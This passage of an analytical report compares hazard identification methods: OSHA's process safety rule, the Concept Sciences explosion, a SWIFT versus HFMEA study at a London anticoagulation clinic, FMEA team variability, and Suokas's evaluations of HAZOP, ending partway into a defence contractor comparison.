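
OSHA's process safety management rule is binding, unlike IEC's guide. The US government's online edition, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, gives the text as of 13 August 2026. The rule applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, or 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. The petrol in DNV's truck weighs about 22 tonnes, nearly five times the limit, but among the rule's exceptions are flammable liquids in ordinary unpressurised tanks that stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. If DNV's storage tank is of that kind, an American site could take the delivery without doing a study under this rule.

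Where the rule does apply, the employer must carry out a "process hazard analysis", OSHA's term for a study that identifies and evaluates the hazards. The employer must use one or more of these methods:

- what-if
- checklist
- what-if/checklist
- HAZOP
- FMEA
- fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it
- "an appropriate equivalent methodology"

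SWIFT isn't on the list by name, but an employer could reasonably describe it as what-if/checklist.

OSHA added the last item on the list in response to industry comments. In the explanation published with the rule, OSHA (1992) wrote that it had first proposed a closed list of six methods. Exxon and others objected that this would exclude better methods developed later, and the American Paper Institute wanted no list at all. Other companies suggested accepting whatever methods the American Institute of Chemical Engineers recognised. OSHA decided instead to allow any appropriate method that could address the required topics.

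Whichever method the employer chooses, the analysis must address seven topics:

- the hazards of the process
- any previous incident that could have had catastrophic consequences in the workplace
- the engineering and administrative controls, and how they depend on one another
- what happens if those controls fail
- facility siting, which includes how close people are to the process
- human factors
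- the range of possible effects on employees if the controls fail, in qualitative terms

OSHA added siting and human factors after public hearings. The draft rule used the phrase "consequence analysis", which companies feared would require them to calculate probabilities or model the spread of gas clouds, so OSHA specified a qualitative evaluation.

The team must have expertise in engineering and in operating the process. At least one employee must have experience of the particular process, and one member must know the method. Unions and companies disagreed over whether the team should include a workforce representative. OSHA decided not to require one, but employers must consult employees and their representatives about the analysis and give them access to it. OSHA also mentions that some companies add a person with no experience of the process to get a fresh view.

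After the study, the employer must promptly resolve the team's recommendations, document what it did and schedule the remaining actions. At least every five years, a team with the same qualifications must update and revalidate the analysis to keep it consistent with the current process. The rule doesn't require the second team to start over, though that team may well notice something the first one missed.

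The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to prevent chemical accidents, reprinted in *Process hazard analysis* by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides. The EPA allows the same methods as OSHA and accepts an analysis done for OSHA as the initial analysis. A company that uses what-if for one agency therefore doesn't need a HAZOP to satisfy the other.

### What follows from treating what-if and HAZOP as alternatives

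OSHA lists the methods in no order of preference. An employer who picks what-if has to show that it is "appropriate to the complexity of the process", but not that a HAZOP would have found nothing more. OSHA added the quoted words to the final text because it was concerned that employers might otherwise choose an unsuitable method.

The required topics are in effect a short prompt list for every team, which makes up for some of the difference between the methods. A HAZOP team that goes from pipe to pipe could easily finish without asking whether the control room is too close to the reactor, but the rule requires it to discuss siting. A what-if team likewise has to discuss the failure of controls, even if nobody thinks to bring it up.

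The US process safety rule gives little guidance on how deeply to study each topic. It does not define "what-if" or set a minimum number of questions. OSHA included descriptions of the methods in its proposal but dropped them from the final rule because it had decided to allow other methods too. Under OSHA's non-mandatory guidance, a team can have as few as two people. The rule does not require OSHA to approve a study before a plant starts up. The employer reviews its own readiness, then audits its own compliance at least every three years.

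A good argument for this freedom is that experienced people are scarce, and a HAZOP of a standard boiler takes hours they could spend on a difficult reactor. The American Petroleum Institute told OSHA that because of this shortage, companies would need at least seven years to complete their first analyses, but OSHA allowed five. OSHA's guidance suggests using a checklist for a boiler or heat exchanger and a HAZOP for the process as a whole, which resembles IEC's idea of using SWIFT to decide what needs closer study.

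The employer has to judge how complex the process is before doing the study, and also pays for the study. This is a small problem when the complexity is obvious in advance, as it is at a refinery. It is a bigger problem when a process has few steps and ordinary-looking equipment but dangerous chemistry. A company might then choose a brief what-if study in good faith because it doesn't yet know about the hazards that call for a more demanding method.

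### The explosion at Concept Sciences

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) described one such process in *The Explosion at Concept Sciences* (2002). Concept Sciences had about 20 full-time employees and a new plant in a shared building near Allentown, Pennsylvania. It planned to sell a 50% solution in water of hydroxylamine, an ammonia-related compound that chip makers use in cleaning fluids.

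The process had four steps: reaction, filtration, distillation and purification. The danger was in the distillation. Workers heated a 30% hydroxylamine solution under vacuum and collected the vapour, which was mostly water at first, so the liquid remaining in the tank became more concentrated. It was designed to reach 80% to 90% before the first phase ended. Weight for weight, hydroxylamine has about the same explosive energy as TNT, and the company's own safety data sheet warned of fire and explosion above about 70%.

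On 19 February 1999, during the first commercial batch, the concentration in the tank rose from about 57% in the morning to 86% just after seven in the evening. Workers shut down the still at about 7:45 and began to wash out any crystals. The tank exploded at 8:14. The blast killed four employees and a manager at a neighbouring business, and injured 14 others.

The company's report on its what-if analysis was one page long. CSB doesn't reproduce the team's questions, but it lists events that the analysis failed to address adequately. Solid crystals could form in the tank and the condenser. Potassium sulphate, a by-product, could build up in the tank or block the heater tubes. Equipment and controls could fail, and the flow and temperature gauges might not be good enough. The analysis also didn't properly address how close the plant was to the public. The team may never have raised these points,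 or it may have raised and dismissed them, and a one-page report is unlikely to show which.

The team did recognise that the process was dangerous. It identified safeguards to protect employees, including remote operation, shielding and blowout walls, which give way in an explosion to release the pressure. The company put none of them in place. This failure to follow up would have been the same if the recommendations had come from a HAZOP. The safeguards might have saved some employees, but they would have done little to reduce the chance of an explosion. The neighbouring manager worked on the other side of a concrete block wall.

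The company also prepared poorly. A standard handbook of chemical hazards described a violent explosion in 1948 near the end of a vacuum distillation of the same chemical, and CSB thinks a literature search would readily have revealed the danger. The company bought equipment before holding a formal design review. It had only sketches and basic flow diagrams of the plant, not standard engineering drawings.

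The method is harder to blame. A HAZOP would have had the real benefit of forcing somebody to produce proper drawings first. But the design intent was to let the tank reach 80% to 90%, so the deviation "more concentration" would have led the team to ask about even stronger solutions. Somebody would have had to compare the intended concentration with the 70% on the safety data sheet to see that normal operation was itself dangerous. A competent HAZOP team would probably have done that, but a competent what-if team could have got there just as quickly by asking, "What if the hydroxylamine gets too strong?" This illustrates the limitation IEC describes, that the design constrains what a HAZOP team considers.

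Experience in making the chemical didn't guarantee safety either. Nissin Chemical in Japan was the world's only supplier until early 1999, yet an explosion there in June 2000 killed four people and injured 58. Nissin used a similar process, and its solution had reached a concentration of 85%. CSB doesn't describe Nissin's hazard review, so we can't tell from this second accident whether a better method would have helped.

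Before Concept Sciences chose the site for its plant, its main customer, Ashland, reviewed a similar building that the company had considered first and called it "not a good location for a chemical process". The zoning officer there couldn't issue a permit. The company then found premises in the next county, in another township also called Hanover, where the zoning rules didn't prohibit chemical plants. The new building was within 900 feet of a daycare centre, which suffered minor damage on a Friday evening.

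Six months after the explosion, OSHA cited the company for several violations, including failure to conduct "an adequate and appropriate process hazard analysis". OSHA therefore did not accept the one-page study, even though what-if is on the list of accepted methods. The company contested the citations and settled in 2001. OSHA kept the citations but no longer classified any as wilful.

In September 2001, a federal court dismissed the criminal indictment of the company's president because it found the rule ambiguous about whether it covered this process at all. The rule's threshold for hydroxylamine is 2,500 pounds. The first batch began with about 9,000 pounds of 30% solution, which contains roughly 2,700 pounds of the chemical.

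## The London anticoagulation clinic: SWIFT and HFMEA tested on the same service

An American employer may choose what-if analysis or FMEA without knowing which would find more hazards, and few researchers have tried both on the same system. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran one workshop with SWIFT and one with HFMEA, the healthcare version of FMEA, at an anticoagulation clinic in London. They compared the hazards found in each workshop with the clinic's known problems.

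The service looks after people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much can cause bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, so patients come in every six to eight weeks for a blood test that measures how quickly their blood clots. A pharmacist uses the result, called the international normalised ratio (INR), and software to set the next dose. The service had more than 30 community sites as well as hospital clinics, and INR was as well controlled in its community patients as in the local hospital's outpatients.

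### Two workshops in one day

Each group consisted of three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. Nobody attended both workshops or had used either method before. The same two facilitators ran both sessions in the same room, SWIFT first and HFMEA second. Holding the sessions on one day kept the groups from discussing them with each other, but the facilitators had heard the first group's ideas before the second session began. They tried to ignore those ideas, but if they failed, the two lists would look more alike than they should.

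Both groups worked from the same hierarchical task analysis, a diagram that breaks a job into tasks and sub-tasks. Researchers had drawn it for an earlier study from interviews, observations and documents. The SWIFT facilitators went through it step by step and asked what would happen if something went wrong, starting with "What if the patient list was not obtained". At the end, the group chose the three hazards it considered most important.

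The HFMEA group asked how each step could fail and why, then scored every failure from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity. A risk matrix converted the two scores into a rating of green, yellow, amber or red. For amber and red failures, the group used a decision tree to determine whether to "proceed" to further analysis.

SWIFT took two hours and HFMEA six, including half an hour for lunch. The researchers had fixed these times in advance to fit everything into a day. Six hours is short for this kind of study. Ashley, Armitage and Neary (2010), in *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care*, advise 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a team's first FMEA, even on a narrow topic. A team would normally use some of that time to map the process, which the clinic group didn't have to do.

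### What each group found

The SWIFT group listed 61 hazards and the HFMEA group 72. Potts and colleagues call them "risks", and most are ways a step could fail. Two of the researchers then compared the lists and decided whether each entry had a full match, a partial match or no match on the other list.

| Part of the work | SWIFT hazards (full / partial / no match) | HFMEA hazards (full / partial / no match) |
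|---|---|---|
| Obtain the patient list | 16 (3 / 1 / 12) | 8 (2 / 1 / 5) |
| Invite the patient | 7 (1 / 2 / 4) | 12 (2 / 3 / 7) |
| Schedule the appointment | 5 (0 / 1 / 4) | 13 (0 / 1 / 12) |
| Obtain recent medical history | 13 (6 / 2 / 5) | 14 (5 / 4 / 5) |
| Obtain the INR | 5 (4 / 1 / 0) | 5 (4 / 0 / 1) |
| Decide the dose and the next visit | 10 (1 / 4 / 5) | 8 (1 / 4 / 3) |
| Conclude the appointment | 5 (2 / 0 / 3) | 12 (2 / 1 / 9) |
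| Total | 61 (17 / 11 / 33) | 72 (16 / 14 / 42) |

More than half the hazards on each list had not even a loose counterpart on the other. The number of matched hazards differs slightly between the lists because one entry could match two on the other list. For example, the SWIFT group's "Patient is unaware of invite" matched separate HFMEA entries for two kinds of invitation. In a typical partial match, the SWIFT group mentioned patients' transport needs and the HFMEA group mentioned special requirements in general.

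Deciding what counts as a match is hard. When the two researchers first compared the lists independently, their chance-corrected agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then added the partial-match category and settled the remaining differences by discussion.

The SWIFT group found a quarter of its hazards in the first part of the diagram. It found only five under scheduling the appointment and five under concluding it, where the HFMEA group found 13 and 12. Perhaps the SWIFT group spent too long on the patient list and had to hurry later, though Potts and colleagues don't report how long it spent on each part.

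The HFMEA group rated 12 of its hazards red and chose to proceed with them. None had a full match in SWIFT. Five had a partial match:

- an inaccurate patient list
- a failure to treat the patient properly between referral and the first appointment
- inaccurate information in the electronic record
- a failure to understand the limits of the software that suggests doses
- a failure to get a second opinion when one is needed

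The other seven had no match at all:

- an incorrect update of the computer system
- losing track of patients who miss appointments
- unclear information from a physical examination
- a wrong dose in the record
- a patient who doesn't understand the new dose
- no way to correct a mistake in the record
- the wrong paperwork for the patient

The SWIFT group partially matched five of these 12 top-rated hazards (42%) and fully or partially matched 30 of all 72 HFMEA hazards (also 42%). So it was about as likely to identify at least part of a top-rated hazard as of any other. This is still disappointing, because one might accept a quick method that misses minor hazards if it reliably catches the worst ones.

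The matching also seems strict in places. One of the SWIFT group's three most important hazards was an incorrect INR in the record, with the note "cannot change INR once entered". The HFMEA group listed a similar hazard, being unable to correct the record. The researchers counted it among the seven with no match, though a more generous reader would call it a partial match.

The other two hazards the SWIFT group chose were incomplete information about a patient and a failed or delayed referral. The HFMEA group had also identified the incorrect INR and the incomplete information, but it didn't rate either as high risk. None of its hazards closely matched the referral problem, though several narrower ones overlapped with it.

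### Why hazards per hour is a poor measure

The SWIFT group found 61 hazards in two hours, or 30.5 an hour. The HFMEA group found 72 in five and a half hours, excluding lunch, or about 13 an hour. Each group had five people, so SWIFT found 6.1 hazards per person-hour, more than twice HFMEA's 2.6.

One problem with the comparison is that the HFMEA group spent part of its time on scores, causes and the decision tree. Another is that people tend to think of the easy hazards first, so any group will probably find fewer per hour as it goes on. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes radiotherapy staff who had little time for discussion and mainly came up with common failures from routine practice. A fairer test would compare the SWIFT list with the hazards the HFMEA group had found after two hours.

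The count also depends on how finely a group divides its hazards. *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a review of 163 articles, found that individual studies identified between one and 388 failures, with a mean of 62.5. A group can raise its count by splitting "wrong dose" into "dose too high" and "dose too low". The hourly rate also gives a late invitation the same weight as a wrong dose.

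A manager choosing between the methods should weigh HFMEA's extra three and a half hours against what it produced in that time, which was scores, causes and a list that included 42 hazards with no counterpart in SWIFT. But a second two-hour SWIFT workshop with five new people might also have produced many new hazards.

Hospitals are short of staff time, and the clinic's HFMEA took 27.5 person-hours while its SWIFT workshop took 10. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate of 96 hours of staff time for an average healthcare FMEA, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Alan Card, who had reviewed the evidence on SWIFT, told Relias Media in *A new way to figure out what went wrong* that there were "no indications" that FMEA's extra time leads to better results. The clinic study gives some indication that it does, but it can't separate the effect of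 the method from that of the extra time.

### Estimating the hazards that neither group found

Potts and colleagues also used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many hazards there were in total. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose a biologist catches 61 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later the biologist catches 72 fish and finds that some number, m, have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample of the lake, the marked share of the catch should be about the same as the marked share of all the fish:

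m / 72 = 61 / N

Here N is the total number of fish, so N = 61 × 72 / m. A small overlap means the lake holds many fish the biologist hasn't caught.

For the clinic, the SWIFT hazards correspond to the marked fish and the HFMEA hazards to the second catch. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match. The SWIFT list of 61 hazards therefore has 17 + 11/2 = 22.5 matches (37%), and the HFMEA list of 72 has 16 + 14/2 = 23 (32%). The midpoint of the two counts is 22.75.

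They used a version of the formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which reduces the error in small samples by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

N = (61 + 1) × (72 + 1) / (22.75 + 1) − 1 = 4,526 / 23.75 − 1 ≈ 190

Potts and colleagues report only the total of 190, which this calculation reproduces. Together the groups found about 110 different hazards (61 + 72 − 22.75), which leaves about 80 that neither found. On this estimate, SWIFT found 32% of the hazards, HFMEA found 38%, and the two together found 58%.

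The total is very uncertain, even if one accepts the method. Counting partial matches as full matches would lower it to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 258. The paper's 95% confidence intervals for the overlap, 26% to 49% of the SWIFT list and 22% to 43% of the HFMEA list, correspond to totals of roughly 140 to 280.

Capture-recapture also depends on assumptions. The hazards must stay the same between the two workshops, which is a reasonable assumption for two sessions on one day. The researchers must be able to recognise when both groups have found the same hazard, and their initial disagreements show that this was difficult. The groups must work independently, so that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. Within a workshop, every hazard must have the same chance of being found.

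The last assumption is almost certainly false, because some hazards are much more obvious than others. For example, a service might have 100 obvious hazards and 100 obscure ones, and each group might have a 60% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each group would list 70 hazards, and the two lists would share 37, of which 36 are obvious and one is obscure. The simple formula would then give a total of 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132 hazards, instead of 200. The large overlap among obvious hazards makes it look as though the groups have nearly finished, although they have missed most of the obscure ones.

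The shared task analysis lowers the estimate further. Both groups worked through the same steps, so they were more likely to think of the same hazards and had little chance of finding any that the diagram left out. If the imaginary service had another 100 hazards outside the diagram and neither group found any, the formula would still give 132, but the true total would be 300.

So 190 is probably too low, and is best read as a rough figure for hazards within the steps on the diagram. It can't be treated as a strict minimum, because overly strict matching would inflate the count.

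The blood test shows how wrong the estimate can be. Each group found five hazards in obtaining the INR, and nearly all of them matched. With 4.25 matches, Chapman's formula gives a total of about six hazards for this part alone, which suggests that the groups had found almost all of them. But neither group mentioned needle safety, and both largely left out the accuracy of the machine that measures clotting.

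### What both groups missed

The researchers knew about these gaps because the service had studied its own safety in other ways. It had carried out root cause analyses to find out why particular incidents happened. Researchers had interviewed staff and observed their work, and a governance board met a few times a year to discuss problems. Potts had co-led the root cause analyses and sat in on the board's meetings.

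| Concern | Who had raised it | What happened in the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Communication with family doctors and other services | Root cause analyses, observation and interviews | Largely absent from both |
| Patients' understanding of their treatment | Earlier safety work | HFMEA group discussed it and set it aside; SWIFT group did not record it |
| Choice and checking of the coagulometer, the machine that measures clotting | Governance board | Largely absent from both |
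| Suitability of the rooms | Governance board | Largely absent from both |
| Hygiene and needle safety | Other safety work | Neither group mentioned it |
| Differences between the electronic record and the patient's paper record | The researchers, when they compared the results | Neither group mentioned it |

Potts and Anderson made this comparison by discussion and did not count matches. Both had worked on the earlier studies, so they knew what to look for but weren't neutral judges of the omissions. The omissions are so broad, though, that a different judge would probably have noticed most of them.

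The HFMEA group "parked" patients' understanding because it didn't fit the structure of the process, and Potts and colleagues write that it never reached the final results. Yet one of the group's 12 top-rated hazards was a failure to make sure that the patient understands the new dose. The group evidently kept only the part of the problem that belonged to a step in the appointment and left out the broader question of whether patients understood their treatment.

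Potts and colleagues blame most of the omissions on scope. The task analysis covered only the work that the service directly controlled, but according to the root cause analyses and interviews, the most serious risks arose when patients passed from one service to another, for example between a family doctor and the clinic. The task analysis had therefore excluded these transfers before either workshop began. Other concerns, such as the suitability of the room, were missing because they aren't steps in the process.

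They see nothing in either method that would stop a team from studying how patients move between services, as long as the scope includes this. They recommend using past incidents to justify the scope's boundary. If a team member raises something outside it, the team should write it down and reconsider the boundary later. They also suggest organising a study by the functions a service has to fulfil, such as making sure patients understand their treatment, instead of by the steps staff carry out.

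The diagnosis is convincing for family doctors and the rooms, but less so for needles, because taking blood is part of obtaining the INR, which was on the diagram. Both groups discussed that step, and each included three pharmacists from a service that regularly takes blood. Perhaps questions about departures from normal practice made them think about wrong results and missed tests rather than injuries to staff. A wider scope alone might not have helped here, but a checklist with an item on sharps would have.

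The participants didn't notice these gaps. All five people in the SWIFT group and four of the five in the HFMEA group said the workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care. They had no other list to compare theirs with, so their confidence is weak evidence that the lists were complete. Nine of the ten did complain about a lack of time.

### SWIFT with the steps already supplied

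The version of SWIFT in this experiment differs from the category-by-category one that DNV and the Ministry of Defence describe. At the clinic, the facilitators gave the team a process already broken into steps and asked questions about each step. "What if the patient list was not obtained" is close to what a HAZOP team would ask after applying the guideword "no" to that step. The facilitators also asked the opening questions, whereas the Ministry wants the team to ask its own.

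The researchers had a good reason for this, because if each group had drawn its own diagram, nobody could have told whether the lists differed because of the methods or the diagrams. But sharing a diagram removed much of what distinguishes SWIFT from a step-by-step method. The category "equipment or instrumentation malfunction" leads fairly directly to the coagulometer, and "external effects or influences" might have made somebody think of family doctors. A SWIFT group that started from such categories could have found both, or it could have run out of time before reaching them.

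The experiment therefore compares a quick and a slow way of examining the same list of steps. It doesn't show how SWIFT performs when a team has no such list, because nobody has had time to write one or because the system is hard to divide into steps.

### Did the SWIFT group learn of new hazards?

Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT "would not appear to be as effective as HFMEA" for analysing clinical processes. Their reasons are that the HFMEA group found more risks and more serious ones, and that the participants' feedback confirmed that SWIFT had neither identified new hazards nor increased their understanding.

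The paper is inconsistent about whether the workshops identified new hazards. According to the text, only HFMEA participants thought that theirs had. But in the table of questionnaire answers, all five SWIFT participants said that their workshop had identified hazards they weren't aware of before, compared with four of the five HFMEA participants. Either the text or the table must be wrong, and nothing else in the paper shows which. The two are consistent on whether the workshops changed participants' understanding of the risks in their work. Four HFMEA participants said that theirs had, compared with only one SWIFT participant.

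The claim about more serious hazards is also difficult to check, because the paper gives colour ratings only for the HFMEA list. The remaining evidence for HFMEA is the 11 extra hazards it found, in nearly three times as many hours, and the opinions of ten people. HFMEA may well be the more effective method for such a service, but this evidence is weak. Potts and colleagues accept that SWIFT could be useful alongside another method, since it identified hazards that HFMEA did not.

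### Two teams using the same method

Because only one group used each method, the differences between the lists might have come from who was in each group. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested how much a group's membership matters by having two teams carry out an FMEA of the same process, the use of vancomycin and gentamicin in hospitals in the same NHS trust. Both antibiotics require careful dosing and monitoring. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes.

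The teams mapped the process similarly, one in eight main steps and the other in ten. Each then identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this overlap as 17%, dividing 17 by the combined total of 100. That total counts the shared failures twice, so it is more natural to say that each team found 34% of the failures the other found.

This is almost the same as the overlap at the London clinic, where HFMEA identified 37% of the SWIFT hazards and SWIFT identified 32% of the HFMEA hazards. Two teams using one method agreed about as little as two teams using different methods. The processes were different, and Shebl's teams drew their own diagrams, so the exact figures aren't closely comparable. Even so, the change of participants alone might explain the low overlap at the clinic, which therefore doesn't show that SWIFT and HFMEA lead people to different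 hazards. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the participants would require several workshops with each method.

Shebl's teams disagreed even more about priorities. Each team scored its failures from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number. One team's numbers ranged from 12 to 168 and the other's from 32 to 576. Both teams listed the failure to give a dose at the right time, but one scored it 100 and the other 576. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. If the hospital had acted on every failure that scored 168 or more, it would have dealt with three on one list and 34 on the other.

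The product of three scores also has no clear meaning, because a severity score of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, give the example of a failure that scores 3 for severity and 8 for both probability and detection, for a total of 192. Raising its severity by one point adds 64. Another failure with the same total scores 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 8 for detection, and one more point of severity adds only 24. The clinic's HFMEA avoided this problem by using a matrix, but its scores were still subjective. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found considerable variation between team members' scores and showed that different ways of combining them can change which failures rank highest.

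Shebl and colleagues also compared the antibiotic teams' lists with incidents staff had reported over three years. Thirteen of the 22 relevant incidents (59%) were of a type the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, and in the remaining two a prescriber had put the wrong route on the drug chart. Omitted doses were the most commonly reported kind of incident, so it's surprising that neither team listed them.

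This figure depends on strict matching too. Both teams had listed a drug that was out of stock, a patient without a cannula and a nurse who hadn't heard about a new prescription, any of which could easily lead to an omitted dose. Counting the causes of an omission as a match would raise the figure well above 59%.

Reported incidents are a weak benchmark because staff report few of the incidents that occur. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, describe a study of 211 operations in which trained observers noted 65 problems per 100 cases, while handwritten cards recorded seven and the electronic reporting system recorded one. A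 list that covers most of the reported incidents may therefore still miss much of what goes wrong.

### Other evidence on SWIFT in healthcare

Card and colleagues reviewed the literature on SWIFT in healthcare in 2012 and found only "limited evidence", which suggested that staff find the method credible and easy to learn and use. This is good reason to expect that a hospital could hold a SWIFT workshop, but it doesn't show how many hazards the workshop would find. Card and colleagues thought SWIFT especially promising as a first stage before a more detailed method, a role that IEC also gives it.

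The people who studied SWIFT in British healthcare were also a small circle. In *Prospective Hazard Analysis*, a report for the Department of Health, Ward, Clarkson and colleagues (2010) thank Card and both of the facilitators who later co-authored the clinic study. They also list Anderson and another author of that study as former members of the project. The review and the experiment were therefore not the work of unconnected groups, though there's nothing wrong with this, and the clinic results were hardly favourable to SWIFT.

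The largest SWIFT exercise in this literature covered planned operations on adults under general anaesthetic. *Promoting patient safety through prospective risk identification* describes how the UK National Patient Safety Agency brought together groups totalling 20 clinical staff, administrators and risk experts. They used a what-if checklist tailored to the topic and looked at everything except the surgery itself. They identified 102 risks and made 95 recommendations, such as removing distractions from the operating theatre and making sure a senior anaesthetist is available.

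The groups judged that their top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk. This figure is useful for deciding where to start, but it does not show how many of the service's hazards the groups found, because the total included only the risks they had thought of. The study also had no second list to compare with the 102 risks. It concluded that healthcare staff can use the technique successfully, but advised them to have an expert facilitator.

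Heideveld-Chevalking and colleagues included this exercise in their review of 20 studies of surgical safety, but classed it as a modified form of HFMEA, so the review's categories don't show that it contains a SWIFT study. Only five of the 20 studies reported how reliable or valid their methods were, and all five used direct observation or questionnaires. The reviewers preferred direct observation, in which somebody watches the work and records what goes wrong. An observer might well have noticed a problem with needles at the London clinic, but observation is possible only once a service is running.

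A more recent review of radiotherapy, *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025), examined 62 studies and found none that used SWIFT. FMEA accounted for 48 of them and variants of it for another six. Six studies used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions in a model of who or what controls a system. The reviewers had searched for phrases such as "hazard analysis" and "failure modes", so they could have missed a study described only as a what-if review, but it's still safe to say that SWIFT is uncommon in the field.

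Hindmarsh and colleagues had hoped to compare the hazards that different studies found, but there was too little overlap. The number of hazards varied widely even when people used the same method on similar work. Three Brazilian cancer centres each used FMEA to study stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims precise beams at a small target, and they listed 135, 104 and 146 failures. An American team that studied radiosurgery found 132 failures with FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions with 472 possible causes with STPA. The totals from the two methods can't be compared directly because failures, unsafe control actions and causes are different things.

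## Finnish process plants and a British defence contract: how much HAZOP finds

People who recommend SWIFT usually compare it with HAZOP, so it matters how much a HAZOP finds. The Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas tried to measure this in the 1980s, when critics were complaining that safety analyses were incomplete and inaccurate. In *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, Suokas (1988) replied that the critics had no sound basis for this, because there had been little scientific evaluation of the methods.

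### Reliability, coverage and validity

Suokas had already tested HAZOP and another method, work safety analysis, for a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. Several analysts examined the same object independently. Suokas then compared each method's results with those of other methods and with information on real accidents. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, give the three formulas that came out of this work:

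- Reliability = hazards one person or team found / all hazards found in the experiment
- Coverage = hazards the method found / all hazards found in the experiment that the method is designed to look for
- Validity = hazards in accident reports that the method also found / all hazards in accident reports

Coverage has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since it leaves out any hazard that the method doesn't set out to find.

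Suppose a HAZOP team finds 30 hazards at a fuel depot, and a second HAZOP team brings the total to 40. The first team's reliability is 30/40, or 75%. People using other methods then find 15 more hazards, 10 of which are of a kind that HAZOP is meant to find. HAZOP's coverage is 40/50, or 80%. If 12 hazards appear in the depot's accident reports and the HAZOP teams listed 8 of them, HAZOP's validity is 8/12, or 67%. A hazard that nobody in the experiment noticed and that hasn't yet caused an accident affects none of these figures.

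According to Caseley and colleagues, Suokas measured HAZOP's coverage at 89% and its validity at 71%. The coverage figure means that HAZOP found most of what it was looking for, judging by what the other methods found. The validity figure is more useful to a plant manager because it means that HAZOP missed more than a quarter of the hazards in the accident reports.

Reliability varied more. It reached 100% for hazards in only one of three experiments, and fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and "determining factors" (permanent pitfalls). Even two teams with equally long lists and nothing in common would score 50%, because each would have half of the combined list.

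In one of Suokas's case studies, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In another, the analysis missed over 40% of the hazards in one subsystem.

Suokas thought many omissions occurred because analysts search by something closer to a rule of thumb than an algorithm. Even HAZOP's step-by-step procedure only takes the team as far as "no flow", and someone still has to think of a blocked filter as the cause. Programming this step also proved difficult. Pasman and Rogers describe HAZID, a HAZOP program from around 2000, for which only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios were correct and useful, though they add that others claim much better results.

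### Would the methods have caught real accidents?

In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) compared four safety methods with a larger set of accidents. They collected descriptions of 51 disturbances and accidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from the FACTS database. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks at how operators can get a task wrong) and the management oversight and risk tree (a chart of the technical and managerial failures that can contribute to an accident).

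The assessors read each description, picked out what had contributed to the accident, and decided which contributors the methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant. Nobody carried out new studies of the seven plants.

| Type of contributor | Validity |
|---|---|
| Physical | 0.66 |
| Human | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All | 0.55 |

So the assessors thought the methods would have identified slightly more than half of the contributors. The 0.55 figure is for the four methods as a group, and HAZOP's own score may have been different, so this figure doesn't contradict the 71% from Suokas's earlier work.

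The scores were probably too high because the assessors knew what had happened. Suppose a maintenance worker leaves a drain valve open and a tank empties onto the floor. An assessor who has read about this can easily see that "less level" would lead a team to the open valve. A team working before the accident would have had dozens of valves to consider. Crawley made the same point about the HAZOP held after the water tank collapsed.

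Another bias might make the scores too low. If a plant's earlier safety work had found a hazard and dealt with it, that hazard would never have caused an accident for Suokas and Pyy to collect, so their sample would contain a disproportionate number of hazards that are hard to find. I don't expect either bias to explain the whole gap between physical and managerial contributors, though, because the same assessors judged both.

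The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process. Misdiagnosis is hard for HAZOP to find because the guidewords apply to process conditions such as flow and temperature, not to what the operator believes. An operator who thinks a full tank is empty may overfill it while following the filling procedure correctly. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to identify general problems with management and information, such as poor training, more often than the specific failings that mattered. They recommended adding detailed analyses of important human activities and collecting operating experience systematically.

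SWIFT might do better here because it has a category for operating errors and other human factors, but Suokas and Pyy didn't include it among their four methods.

### Two contractors analyse the same military equipment

Caseley and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to compare two full-scale hazard studies because the UK Ministry of Defence was paying two competing contractors to design the same equipment for a vehicle or other mobile platform on land. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard. Their safety engineers had similar experience and spent almost the same time on three tasks related to hazard identification (344 and 350 hours). Both teams used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects.

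An independent safety auditor compared the two hazard logs halfway through this phase of the project. A second auditor, who hadn't seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end. The first comparison has two versions because the Ministry had proposed extra features that it later abandoned.

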